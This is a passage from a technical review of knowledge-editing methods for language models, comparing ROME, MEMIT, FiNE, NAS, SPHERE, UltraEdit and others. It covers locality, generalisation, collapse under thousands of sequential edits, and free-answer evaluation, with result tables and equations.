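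The experiment covers one behaviour in one model. Truthfulness is broader than a single fact, so more locations may influence it. Location still mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. The main score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so two locations with equal scores could still differ in their effects on unrelated prompts.

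### How the new answer reaches the output

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) looked for the relevant parts of the network after the edit instead of before. They used an attribution method that splits a token's log probability into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP parts. Subtracting the unedited model's contributions from the edited model's shows which parts now support the new answer and which have stopped supporting the old one.

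They applied this to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B after single edits with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and also with in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The pattern was similar for all four methods. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. MLP layers contributed almost nothing to the new answer in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama-2.

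ROME and MEMIT change only MLP matrices, but their edits depend on attention to affect the answer. Both methods write the new value at the last token of the subject, while the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry information from one position to the other. The attribution results are consistent with this route, which could also explain why both methods did poorly on CounterFact+.

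Attribution is observational, so Cao and colleagues also used it to design an intervention. Their method, MEGA, leaves the weights unchanged and shifts hidden states in a range of middle and later layers when a detector recognises a relevant prompt. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, MEGA generalised to 93 percent of rephrased prompts, compared with 80 percent for ROME and 85 percent for SAKE, a similar method that acts only on the last layer. MEMIT preserved 99 percent of unrelated answers, compared with 87 percent for MEGA, but its edits succeeded less often.

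The gain did not carry over consistently to a second dataset, which tests aliases, reasoning and other relations of the same subject. There, MEGA's average equalled SAKE's on GPT-2 XL and was below ROME's on Llama-2, at 0.42 against 0.50. The range of layers was also wide and varied with the dataset. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it was 15 to 40 for CounterFact and 31 to 47 for the second dataset. These results modestly support using attribution to choose where to edit. Cao and colleagues tracked only the new and old answers, so their results don't show which parts of the network disturb the rest of the distribution.

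### FiNE: choosing single neurons

ROME changes a whole matrix. FiNE, the method presented in *Precise Localization of Memories*, changes about 20 neurons per fact. A neuron here is one of Geva and colleagues' memory cells. FiNE scores neuron $i$ by how much it directly adds to the logit of the *old* answer $t$:

$$c_{i,t} = k_i\,(w_t \cdot v_i).$$

Here $k_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, $v_i$ is the vector it adds per unit of activation, and $w_t$ is the old answer's row in the output matrix. The score excludes the neuron's indirect effect through later layers. FiNE ranks the neurons in all layers except the last few and selects the highest-scoring ones for each token of the old answer. It then uses gradient descent to find a vector $z_i$ to add to each selected neuron's $v_i$.

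ROME and MEMIT use the same key for a subject regardless of which fact about it the prompt concerns, and the tests concentrate on this known weakness. For example, the researchers changed Jean Smart's occupation from voice actor to cello teacher in Llama-2 7B. The model then gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic after the ROME edit and Hungary after the MEMIT edit, but still answered Seattle after the FiNE edit.

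The table shows results for single edits to Llama 3 8B. "Other relations" is the share of other facts about the subject that stayed the same, and "other valid answers" tests whether the model kept the remaining answers when a question has more than one.

| | Edit success | Aliases of the subject | Other relations | Other valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 | 31.5 |
| MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
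| LoRA fine-tuning | 100.0 | 79.5 | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 63.0 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 | 54.7 |

FiNE scored almost 49 points higher than ROME on other relations, and still scored 42 points higher when the neurons were random. The results on GPT-J and Llama-2 were similar, and on these two models random neurons did slightly better than chosen ones on some locality scores. On GPT-J this may be because more of the random edits failed. The choice of neurons mattered more for generalisation. In all three models, the edit carried over to aliases of the subject less often with random neurons.

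So precise localisation accounts for little of the locality gain, and the choice of layer does not account for it either. When restricted to layer 5 of Llama-2, the layer that ROME edits, FiNE preserved 80 percent of other relations, compared with 49 percent for ROME. A likelier cause is the form of the edit. ROME has to write its new value at the subject's last token, but FiNE's gradient descent can use neurons that activate only after the model has processed the whole question.

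Excluding the last few layers from editing did matter. Without this rule, FiNE's score for other relations in Llama-2 fell from 92.6 to 75.5 percent, and the model's text became much more repetitive. Even with the rule, FiNE's fluency was lower than ROME's in all three models.

The locality test also has a gap, because fewer than 1 percent of the locality prompts in the main dataset concern a different subject. FiNE picks neurons because they promote the old answer, and these neurons may well serve other facts with the same answer. To change the actress Pooja Hegde's citizenship from India to Terengganu in GPT-J, it selected a neuron whose most strongly promoted tokens include "Delhi" and "Gujarat". Changing that neuron's output could affect the model's answers about other people from India. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts would reveal this, but the main dataset's locality prompts mostly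 can't.

### What a neuron edit has in common with ROME

In terms of the earlier equations, FiNE's change to one neuron alters a layer's output for any other key $k'$ by

$$\Delta k' = k'_i\,z_i.$$

ROME's update for a single fact also adds a fixed vector, scaled by $k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k'$, which depends on every entry of the other text's key $k'$, whereas FiNE's scale depends on only one entry. A neuron edit is therefore selective only if the neuron is inactive on other texts.

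The number of changed weights is a poor way to compare these edits. In Llama-2 7B, FiNE changes about 97,000 weights per fact, while ROME changes about 45 million. But ROME's update is the outer product of a vector with 11,008 entries and one with 4,096, so about 15,000 numbers describe it completely, fewer than FiNE's edit requires.

Geva and colleagues found that a neuron can also respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. An editor can strengthen or weaken a feature by adding or subtracting its direction. A recognisable label such as "France" doesn't show how many prompts activate the feature. These edits should therefore be checked in the same way as FiNE, by changing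 random features by an equal amount for comparison and by testing prompts about other subjects.

### Weight edits written by frontier models

A direction in the residual stream can also represent a whole task. Worked examples in a prompt shift the hidden state at its last token in nearly the same direction for every question, and this shift is called a task vector. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked frontier models to write the behaviour that such examples produce into the weights of the 494-million-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B.

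The editors were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each editor worked in a Python session with access to the small model's weights and 16 examples of a task. The editor could run the small model 50 times but could not compute gradients. The six tasks were antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English to French, doubling a number and adding 7. After the edit, the small model had to do the task with no examples in the prompt, in a fixed format with the labels "Input:" and "Output:".

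In the sparsest edits, the editor rewrote a few nearly unused MLP neurons. It set their incoming weights to activate them at the end of a prompt in this format, and their outgoing weights to add the task vector. The table compares the finished edits with gradient training on the same 16 examples. The divergence compares the edited model's first answer token with that of the unedited model given the examples. A low value therefore means a close match to the intended behaviour, but doesn't imply a lack of side effects. For the unedited model without examples, the divergence was 4.3 to 5.5.

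| | Weights changed (median) | Accuracy | KL divergence from the prompted model | Accuracy, new wording | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, 16 examples in the prompt | 0 | 89.3 | 0 | 89.1 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 88.5 | 0.34 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4,358,075 | 90.4 | 0.26 | 31.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 374,080 | 93.0 | 0.23 | 16.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 545,664 | 92.6 | 0.91 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
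| Rank-one gradient update | 4,358,143 | 88.2 | 0.30 | 48.1 | 6.9 |
| LoRA | 22,020,064 | 87.9 | 0.33 | 59.6 | 12.6 |
| Training to match the prompted model | 494,015,687 | 88.0 | 0.24 | 61.9 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 494,018,107 | 86.5 | 0.30 | 56.0 | 11.1 |

Fable 5.1 matched the accuracy of gradient training while changing a tiny fraction of the weights, and the divergences were mostly similar. No difference in accuracy between the editors and the gradient methods was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The count of changed weights again exaggerates the contrast, because the rank-one update changes 4.4 million weights but has only about 5,800 free parameters.

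The accuracies cover only finished runs. Fable 5.1 finished 16 of 18 runs and Opus 5.5 finished 14, while gradient training always finishes. If the unfinished runs are included, with each model scored as the editor left it, Opus 5.5 drops to 80.5 percent, below all four gradient methods. Fable 5.1 rises slightly, to 89.7 percent, because the models from its two unfinished runs could add 7 almost perfectly. But one of those models had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which rises as the model gives real text less probability, was 874 instead of 17.

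The editors also had more information than the gradient methods. In about half of the runs the researchers checked, the editor had added examples from its own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas banned such examples, Fable 5.1 reached 79.5 percent on the first of three data splits, while the gradient methods scored 85.5 to 87.5 percent. Gemini 4 Argon, tested on all three splits, stayed within 2.5 points of every gradient method.

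The edits' biggest weakness was their sensitivity to wording. When the prompt used "Q:" and "A:" instead, Fable 5.1's edits scored 13 percent and the rank-one gradient update scored 48 percent. This is expected, because Fable 5.1's edits rely on neurons that respond to the original format. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they would score its edits on four wordings. Its average across the four rose from 32 to 78 percent, but its accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 percent and its median edit grew to 8.7 million weights. On five wordings that GPT-6 Astra had not seen, these edits scored 21 percent, within the gradient methods' range of 17 to 30 percent.

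### Few changed weights can still change many outputs

In this study, smaller edits did less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5 percent, while 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did. Perplexity is a limited check, however, because it depends only on the probability of the word that actually comes next, and ordinary text rarely contains the prompt format on which the edits act.

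Gemini 4 Argon's edits, two of which changed only 4,478 weights, did more harm to other tasks in the same format, reducing accuracy by an average of 13 points even with examples in the prompt. Activation measurements suggest that the neurons had learned to recognise the format rather than the task. In the edits built from neurons, the largest neuron's median activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. Gradient training reduced accuracy on other tasks by similar amounts, from 7 to 13 points, so the interference isn't specific to sparse edits.

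A test with two tasks in one model gives a more extreme case. Gemini 4 Argon first wrote an edit for antonyms, which scored 90.5 percent, and then one for capitals. The second edit changed none of the weights used by the first, yet accuracy on antonyms fell to zero. The second edit had copied the starting vectors of "Country" and "Capital" into the tokens "Input" and "Output", so the model treated every question in this format as one about a capital city. Two starting vectors in this model hold only 1,792 numbers, but changing them affected every prompt in the test because each prompt contains both tokens.

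Conversely, an edit can change many weights with little effect on ordinary text. Fine-tuning changed more than 99.9 percent of Qwen's weights but raised its average perplexity only from 17.34 to 17.48. On Mistral 7B, an edit by Gemini 4 Argon changed 118 million weights and left perplexity unchanged at 7.7.

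## Stress tests: thousands of edits in one model

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the effect of making hundreds or thousands of successive edits to the same model. With ROME and MEMIT, the model got worse slowly at first and then broke down abruptly. Some newer methods can make more than 15,000 edits without this collapse, but they still change many answers about neighbouring subjects.

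### Slow decline and sudden collapse

The researchers drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact requests, with no subject repeated, and applied each set to GPT-J one edit at a time. They compared ROME with constrained fine-tuning of the same layer. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether new edits still worked, whether earlier edits persisted, and how well the model did on four language tasks, including sentiment classification and paraphrase detection.

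With fine-tuning, new edits succeeded but erased most of the earlier ones, so the model never retained more than a handful. The edits were made one at a time, a depth-first schedule that Yang and colleagues later identified as a cause of forgetting, so the result doesn't apply to fine-tuning on all the requests together.

Performance declined more slowly with ROME. At first, nearly every new edit worked, while the scores for neighbourhood prompts, earlier edits and language tasks gradually fell. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample, the model suddenly lost most of its earlier edits and could no longer do any of the four tasks. New edits also began to fail.

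Models lasted longer under MEMIT than under ROME. In a run of 2,000 single edits, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 and forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. Its task scores held up well, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed. MEMIT's edits also failed more often than ROME's, which may explain some of its advantage, since weaker edits disturb a model less.

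### Single ROME edits that disable a model

Gupta and colleagues then took the edits at which ROME had collapsed and applied each one to a fresh copy of the model, which still broke. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. When they repeated the test with MEMIT, the edit that had triggered the collapse was harmless on its own.

They concluded that disabling edits are a fundamental limitation of ROME. The equations do contain a weakness of this kind. For a single fact, ROME's total squared change to the preserved outputs is

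$$\left\|\Delta_{\text{ROME}}K_0\right\|^2 = \frac{\left\|r\right\|^2}{q},$$

where $q = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$ is small if the edited key is short or points in a direction that is common in ordinary text. ROME has to make the whole change $r$ at the edited key, so its disturbance has no upper limit as $q$ approaches zero. MEMIT's can't exceed a quarter of $\|r\|^2$.

However, *The Fall of ROME* (2024) traced the collapses to the code. ROME's formula uses one key throughout, but the code combined a key averaged over random prefixes with the key from the bare prompt. The denominator was then a product of two different keys, and such a product can be close to zero even when $q$ is not. In the earlier toy layer, where $C_0$ has diagonal entries 4 and 1, the key $(2, 2)$ gives $q = 5$. If the other version of the key were $(2, -0.49)$, the denominator would be 0.02 and the update would be 250 times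 too large. The two versions differed most when the subject was the first token of the prompt. Using the prefix-averaged key throughout prevented the collapses.

Gupta and colleagues' ROME results therefore reflect both a coding error and the effects of sequential editing. MEMIT's collapse after 1,400 edits needs a different explanation.

### Overlapping keys and growing weights

Gradual forgetting happens partly because keys overlap. In ROME's formula, a later edit with key $k'$ changes the output for an earlier edit's key $k$ in proportion to $k'^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$, which is rarely exactly zero. Suppose each later edit moves the earlier output by 1 percent of the change the earlier edit made. After 1,000 later edits, the total shift is typically 32 percent of the original change if the directions are random, and ten times the original change if they are all the same.

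Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, propose a second mechanism that could explain the sudden collapse. They consider ROME-style edits to one matrix and simplify the formula by treating ordinary keys as equally strong in every direction. An edit with key $k$ that replaces the value $v$ with $v^*$ then changes the squared length, or norm, of the matrix by

$$\frac{\|v^*\|^2 - \|v\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

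The matrix therefore grows whenever an edit replaces a value vector with a longer one. The researchers found that both the old and new value vectors get longer as the matrix grows, and that the new ones lengthen faster. Each edit thus enlarges the matrix, which lengthens the new values in later edits.

If these relations hold and the keys keep roughly the same length, the squared norm grows exponentially. If it grew by 0.1 percent per edit, it would double after about 700 edits and be almost 150 times its original size after 5,000. In MEMIT runs on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly, and editing performance fell as the norm grew. MEMIT's limit on the search vector doesn't prevent this growth, because the limit is a fraction of the hidden state's current length, which can grow too.

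### Damage to the geometry of related entities

Some entities belong to an order, such as the months of the year, and an edit to one can disturb the rest. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this with 2,048 artificial entities, which they arranged at random in three separate circles. Each fact names the entity one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another on one of the circles, which gives 24 relations.

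A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through these facts recalled 94 to 99 percent of them, depending on the circle, and answered 79 to 94 percent of held-out questions that combined two relations. The model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring when projected into two dimensions. So the model had learned the circular order as well as the individual facts.

The researchers then used ROME to change one fact at a time, replacing the correct entity with one that was one to four places away on the circle. To measure the distortion, they computed the distance between every pair of entity vectors before and after the edit. With $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ as the two tables of distances, the distortion is

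$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F},$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The table shows the averages for facts on a different circle, which the edit should have left alone.

| Places between the old and new answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 1.80 | 20.84 | 25.32 | 27.28 |
| Change in recall (percentage points) | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |

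When the new answer was two or more places away, a single edit destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these corrective edits, distortion and accuracy loss were closely correlated ($r^2 = 0.905$).

The distortion measure doesn't distinguish a change in shape from a change in size. If every distance doubles, $R$ is 1 even though the ring keeps its shape. If the figures in the table are plain ratios, a value of 27 also means the distances grew enormously, so part of the damage could come from vector length rather than a broken ring. A more distant answer may also require a larger weight change, which would increase both distortion and errors. Nishi and colleagues regard their results as compelling evidence of a causal link but don't claim to have proved it.

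The study found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct. It used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the order of the months, such as changing the model's answer for the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the new answers were from the truth, the more the model's ring-shaped representation of the months broke up and the lower the model scored on a reasoning test. This supports the idea in a real language model, although 36 contradictory edits about only 12 months are a much harsher test than ordinary fact editing.

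### Norm anchors: giving new values a fixed length

Liu, Zhu and colleagues' repair, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), interrupts the growth of the matrix. Before editing begins, they make trial edits on the unedited model and record the typical length $\tau$ of a new value vector. Each later edit keeps the direction that the search finds but rescales the vector to this length:

$$v^* \leftarrow \frac{\tau}{\|v^*\|}\,v^*.$$

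Under the same assumptions as before, the expected norm of the matrix now approaches a finite limit. The researchers tested NAS on the full CounterFact and zsRE streams, with 20,877 and 19,086 edits, one at a time. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

| | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: generalisation | CounterFact: locality | zsRE: reliability | zsRE: generalisation | zsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
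| Unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 | 36.1 | 35.1 | 32.1 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.7 | 62.0 | 40.9 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 22.3 | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| UltraEdit | 60.1 | 52.9 | 43.9 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 50.3 |
| NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 93.2 | 88.3 | 32.2 |

MEMIT's CounterFact scores come from a model that has stopped working, even though they look like partial success. The reliability and locality scores add up to exactly 100 before rounding, as they would if the model ranked each pair of answers the same way whatever the prompt.

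NAS kept the model usable, but its CounterFact locality was 29 points below the unedited model's. Its gain over AlphaEdit was much smaller on Qwen2.5 7B, where AlphaEdit generalised slightly better on CounterFact and was slightly more reliable on zsRE.

How much NAS helps depends on the editing method it is added to. In a separate test on Llama, it postponed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to beyond 21,000. The NAS results in the table therefore probably come from AlphaEdit with NAS. These interventions are better evidence for the feedback mechanism than the earlier correlation between norm and performance. But MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits, which suggests that controlling the length of new values isn't enough to prevent collapse.

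### SPHERE: keeping the rows of a matrix spread out

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, look at the directions of the rows in the edited matrix. If every row $w_i$ is scaled to length one, giving $\hat w_i$, the rows become points on a high-dimensional sphere. The researchers measure how evenly these points are spread with hyperspherical energy:

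$$E = \sum_{i\ne j}\|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|^{-s}, \qquad s > 0.$$

The energy rises when rows cluster. In runs of up to 5,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3 8B, sharp changes in energy coincided with drops in editing performance across six methods.

The researchers also prove that, for orthonormal inputs and small weight changes, the change in energy sets a lower bound on the change in the layer's outputs. However, the outputs can change while the energy stays the same. Doubling every weight, for example, doubles all the outputs but leaves the scaled rows unchanged. Hyperspherical energy therefore can't detect the kind of uniform growth that NAS is meant to prevent.

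Their repair, SPHERE, finds the input directions to which the matrix responds most strongly and weakens any update along them. If the columns of $U$ contain these directions, SPHERE replaces an update $\Delta$ with

$$\Delta\,(I - \alpha UU^{\top}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the update along these directions it removes. AlphaEdit's projection instead blocks directions that are common among ordinary keys, and the researchers combined the two in their main test.

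After 15,000 edits on Llama in batches of 100, SPHERE raised zsRE reliability from 86.6 to 90.0 percent and locality from 28.8 to 45.4 percent. The gain in reliability was larger on CounterFact, where an edit counted as successful only if the right answer was the model's top choice. AlphaEdit scored 4.4 percent on this test and SPHERE scored 52.9 percent. SPHERE also kept Llama's scores on four general tasks near their original level, whereas with the other methods they fell towards zero.

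Locality on CounterFact remained poor, at 5.0 percent compared with 18.1 percent for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5 7B, Liu and colleagues stopped at 5,000 edits because further edits caused the model to collapse with every method. SPHERE delays the collapse, but the general task scores again don't reflect much of the damage to neighbouring facts.

### UltraEdit and lifelong normalisation

For each edit, UltraEdit takes the key and the error vector from one gradient computation instead of searching for a target vector. The outer product of these two vectors gives a fine-tuning step. It then subtracts a running mean from each entry and divides by a running standard deviation. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this step lifelong normalisation, because the running statistics cover all the edits so far.

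UltraEdit then solves for a weight change that produces the scaled outputs while staying small:

$$\Delta = VH^{\top}(HH^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $H$ are the keys in the current batch, and the columns of $V$ are the desired output changes, which point opposite to the normalised error vectors. The formula has the same form as MEMIT's, but the penalty $\lambda I$ applies equally to all key directions, whereas MEMIT's penalty gives more protection to directions that are common in ordinary text.

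Subtracting the mean removes what the error vectors have in common. For example, if every edit also pushed the model towards short answers, that push would build up from batch to batch without the subtraction. Ma and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each update has a bounded expected size and updates for unrelated edits become nearly orthogonal. The interference between two updates depends on both how much their keys overlap and how similar their error vectors are, so it can be small even when the keys overlap.

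The analysis requires the distribution of error vectors to change more and more slowly as editing continues. Bounded updates don't guarantee this, since updates of constant size can keep shifting the distribution at a constant rate. The researchers can't observe the true change, so they show that their running estimates stabilise. But this is weak evidence for the assumption, because a running average moves less with each new batch simply because it covers more data.

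The ablation, which switches off one component at a time, is also hard to interpret. The researchers tested StableEdit, their modified version of UltraEdit, on Mistral 7B with about 20,000 edits from the WikiBigEdit dataset. Without normalisation, reliability fell from 78.9 to 39.1 percent, which they describe as a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model also scores 39.1 percent, and its generalisation and locality scores almost exactly match those of the failed run, so the edits in that run barely changed the model. Removing normalisation also shrinks the updates, and a fair comparison would have increased their strength to compensate.

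After 20,000 zsRE edits on Llama 3 8B Instruct, in batches of 100, UltraEdit reached 90.1 percent reliability and 87.4 percent generalisation, while MEMIT had collapsed. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, UltraEdit still had 69.0 percent reliability and 63.6 percent generalisation. StableEdit, which adds practice edits at the start and a fuller form of normalisation, raised these to 72.4 and 66.9 percent.

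After 500,000 edits with UltraEdit, locality was 52.3 percent, above the unedited model's 38.9 percent, so the model's answers to unrelated questions had changed, perhaps because it had learned the dataset's format. On CounterFact, where the test prompts concern similar subjects, UltraEdit's locality in the NAS comparison fell from 89.8 to 43.9 percent.

### A theoretical limit on editing weights

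Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem lies deeper, in the geometry of a model's hidden states. They collect hidden states from $n$ inputs and find their principal directions, along some of which the states barely vary. If an edit moves the hidden state by $c_k$ along direction $k$, its size relative to the normal variation is

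$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the singular value that measures how much the original states vary along that direction. When $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small edit is large by comparison. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the largest singular value is about 40 million times the smallest.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The hidden states vary strongly along some directions and very little along others.
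- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to hold.
- The principal directions stay roughly the same as edits accumulate.

In the worst case, where all the edits push the same way, the relative change along a weak direction grows in proportion to the number of edits. The researchers' measurements show that the third assumption fails in long runs because the weak directions drift rapidly. They expect this drift to make the damage worse than the formula predicts.

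This limit applies to relative changes in hidden states, not to the model's answers. A change can be large relative to a direction's normal variation and still be too small to affect any word's probability, because logits shift with the absolute size of the change. Later layers would have to amplify the weak direction for the change to affect the output. Ren and colleagues accept that a large $R_k$ doesn't directly imply failure. They find that it tracks falling reliability closely for MEMIT, with a rank correlation of −0.96, but not for AlphaEdit, where the correlation is −0.20 and not statistically significant.

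The repairs escape different parts of the argument:

- NAS should stop the steady growth. For an input $x$, the total change in the edited layer's output is at most $\|W_T - W_0\|\,\|x\|$ after $T$ edits, so it can't grow without limit if the matrix norm stays bounded.
- UltraEdit should slow the growth. If the updates are equal in size and exactly orthogonal, 200 of them add up to about 14 times one update, compared with 200 times in the worst case.
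- SPHERE offers no such guarantee. It restricts the inputs that trigger an update, while the weak directions in Ren and colleagues' argument are directions of the output.

None of the three repairs removes the basic ratio, because any change along a sufficiently weak direction is large relative to that direction. Whether this harms the model has to be tested, and Ren and colleagues' main comparison includes AlphaEdit but none of these repairs. After the full set of zsRE edits on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 69.5 percent on reliability but 8.4 percent on locality. A method that looks up new facts in an external store, without changing the weights, beat every weight-editing method Ren and colleagues tested.

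Ren and colleagues' conclusion that weight edits consistently damage core abilities is too broad. Yang and colleagues' 100,000-edit fine-tuning run kept general test scores almost intact, and Jeong and colleagues' 150,000-edit KLOD run preserved about 60 percent of unrelated answers. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say their results don't rule out weight editing.

### From a collapse back to one edit

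Small shifts add up, so long runs can reveal side effects that are too small to detect after one edit. But we can't infer the size of each shift from the size of a collapse. If a model fails after 1,400 edits of equal size, each edit is 1/1,400 the size of the total change when all the edits push in the same direction, but about 1/37 when their directions are random. If the matrix norm grows exponentially, the last edits also do far more damage than the first, so dividing the total damage by the number of edits would overstate the harm that one edit does to an unedited model.

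On 1,000 separate single edits, each starting from the original model, adding NAS changed MEMIT's locality by only 0.06 points and AlphaEdit's by 0.18. In long runs, however, it made MEMIT last almost four times as long and AlphaEdit more than five times as long. Single-edit tests can therefore miss large differences that appear after thousands of edits.

A single edit can also do severe damage, as ROME's disabling edits and many of the edits to the artificial circles did. To judge the harm of one edit, researchers have to measure it on a fresh model, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did when they measured changes in the next-token distribution.

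## Behavioural tests: consequences of a fact, free answers and later training

An edit can also change too little. The musician Spike Hughes came from London. If an edit changes a model's answer to Philadelphia, the model should also name cheesesteaks when asked for a famous food from his home city. A model that only completes "Spike Hughes originates from" with "Philadelphia" passes the reliability test but gets the food question wrong. Researchers call such consequences of an edit ripple effects, and questions that chain two or more facts multi-hop questions.

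Two early benchmarks tested whether models pick up the consequences of an edited fact. MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses multi-hop questions, and RippleEdits (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) covers other simple implications. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that editing methods generally did poorly on both.

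In *Locate-then-Edit for Multi-Hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to which layers are edited. When a question only implies the subject of its second fact, models retrieve that fact from deeper MLP layers than they use for a direct question, and the usual edits don't change those layers. An edit about Philadelphia's food could therefore work when the question names Philadelphia but fail when the model has to work out the city first.

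### When the model writes its own answer

*The Mirage of Model Editing* tested whether edits can correct mistakes that models really make. Its dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections. The researchers took the questions that Llama-2 7B had got wrong, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked each question again under ordinary test conditions. Six editing methods averaged 38.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 96 percent under the usual editing tests.

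The average includes two methods that store edits outside the original weights and scored very low, GRACE at 1.2 percent and WISE at 21.6 percent. MEMIT scored 55.2 percent, ROME 58.5 and the fine-tuning method FT-M 61.1. The order was different on Llama 3 8B, where ROME scored 69.1, MEMIT 64.9 and FT-M 56.0.

The two kinds of test differ in four ways, one of which is teacher forcing. The researchers changed these settings one at a time on a random sample of 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

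| Reliability on QAEdit (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The answer ends where the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change reduces the performance of all three methods the most. The usual tests cut the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever comes next. When allowed to continue, one edited model named "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics and then repeated the name continually. Others added false statements after a correct answer.

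Much of the fall therefore comes from the model failing to stop after it answers. Without instructions before the question, the model edited with FT-M gave the right answer every time when the test cut the output to length, but passed only 20.2 percent of the time when it didn't. Llama 3 8B has no chat training, so the unedited model may also keep writing after a correct answer. Training on an end-of-text marker, as Yang and colleagues did with LocFT-BF, should help with this fault.

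Sequential editing widened the gap between the methods. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, FT-M still answered 23 to 53 percent of the edited questions correctly, depending on the model, while MEMIT answered at most 0.2 percent. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but it still scored below 30 percent on Llama 3 8B.

### When the new answer follows the subject around

An edit can succeed on its own prompt and still make the new answer appear where it doesn't belong. Researchers call this edit overfitting. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for it, EVOKE, and Ye and colleagues used it again in October 2026 with newer models. After the Spike Hughes edit, EVOKE checks these prompts, among others:

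- "The profession of Spike Hughes is", which has the same subject but a different relation. The answer should be "musician".
- "Max Mosley originates from", which has a different subject but the same relation. The answer should be "London".
- The same Max Mosley prompt with the edited fact stated in front of it, as in CounterFact+.
- The multi-hop question about food.

The overfitting rate is the share of prompts on which the edit's new answer is more probable than the correct one. The first four columns of the table give this rate after single edits, where lower is better. The last column gives a separate score for multi-hop questions in a normal chat, where higher is better.

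| | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation | Edit stated first | Multi-hop | Multi-hop in chat (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 2.2 | 10.4 | 30.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 71.3 | 17.8 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 | 45.2 | 32.6 | 55.0 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unedited | 6.3 | 13.8 | 35.7 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
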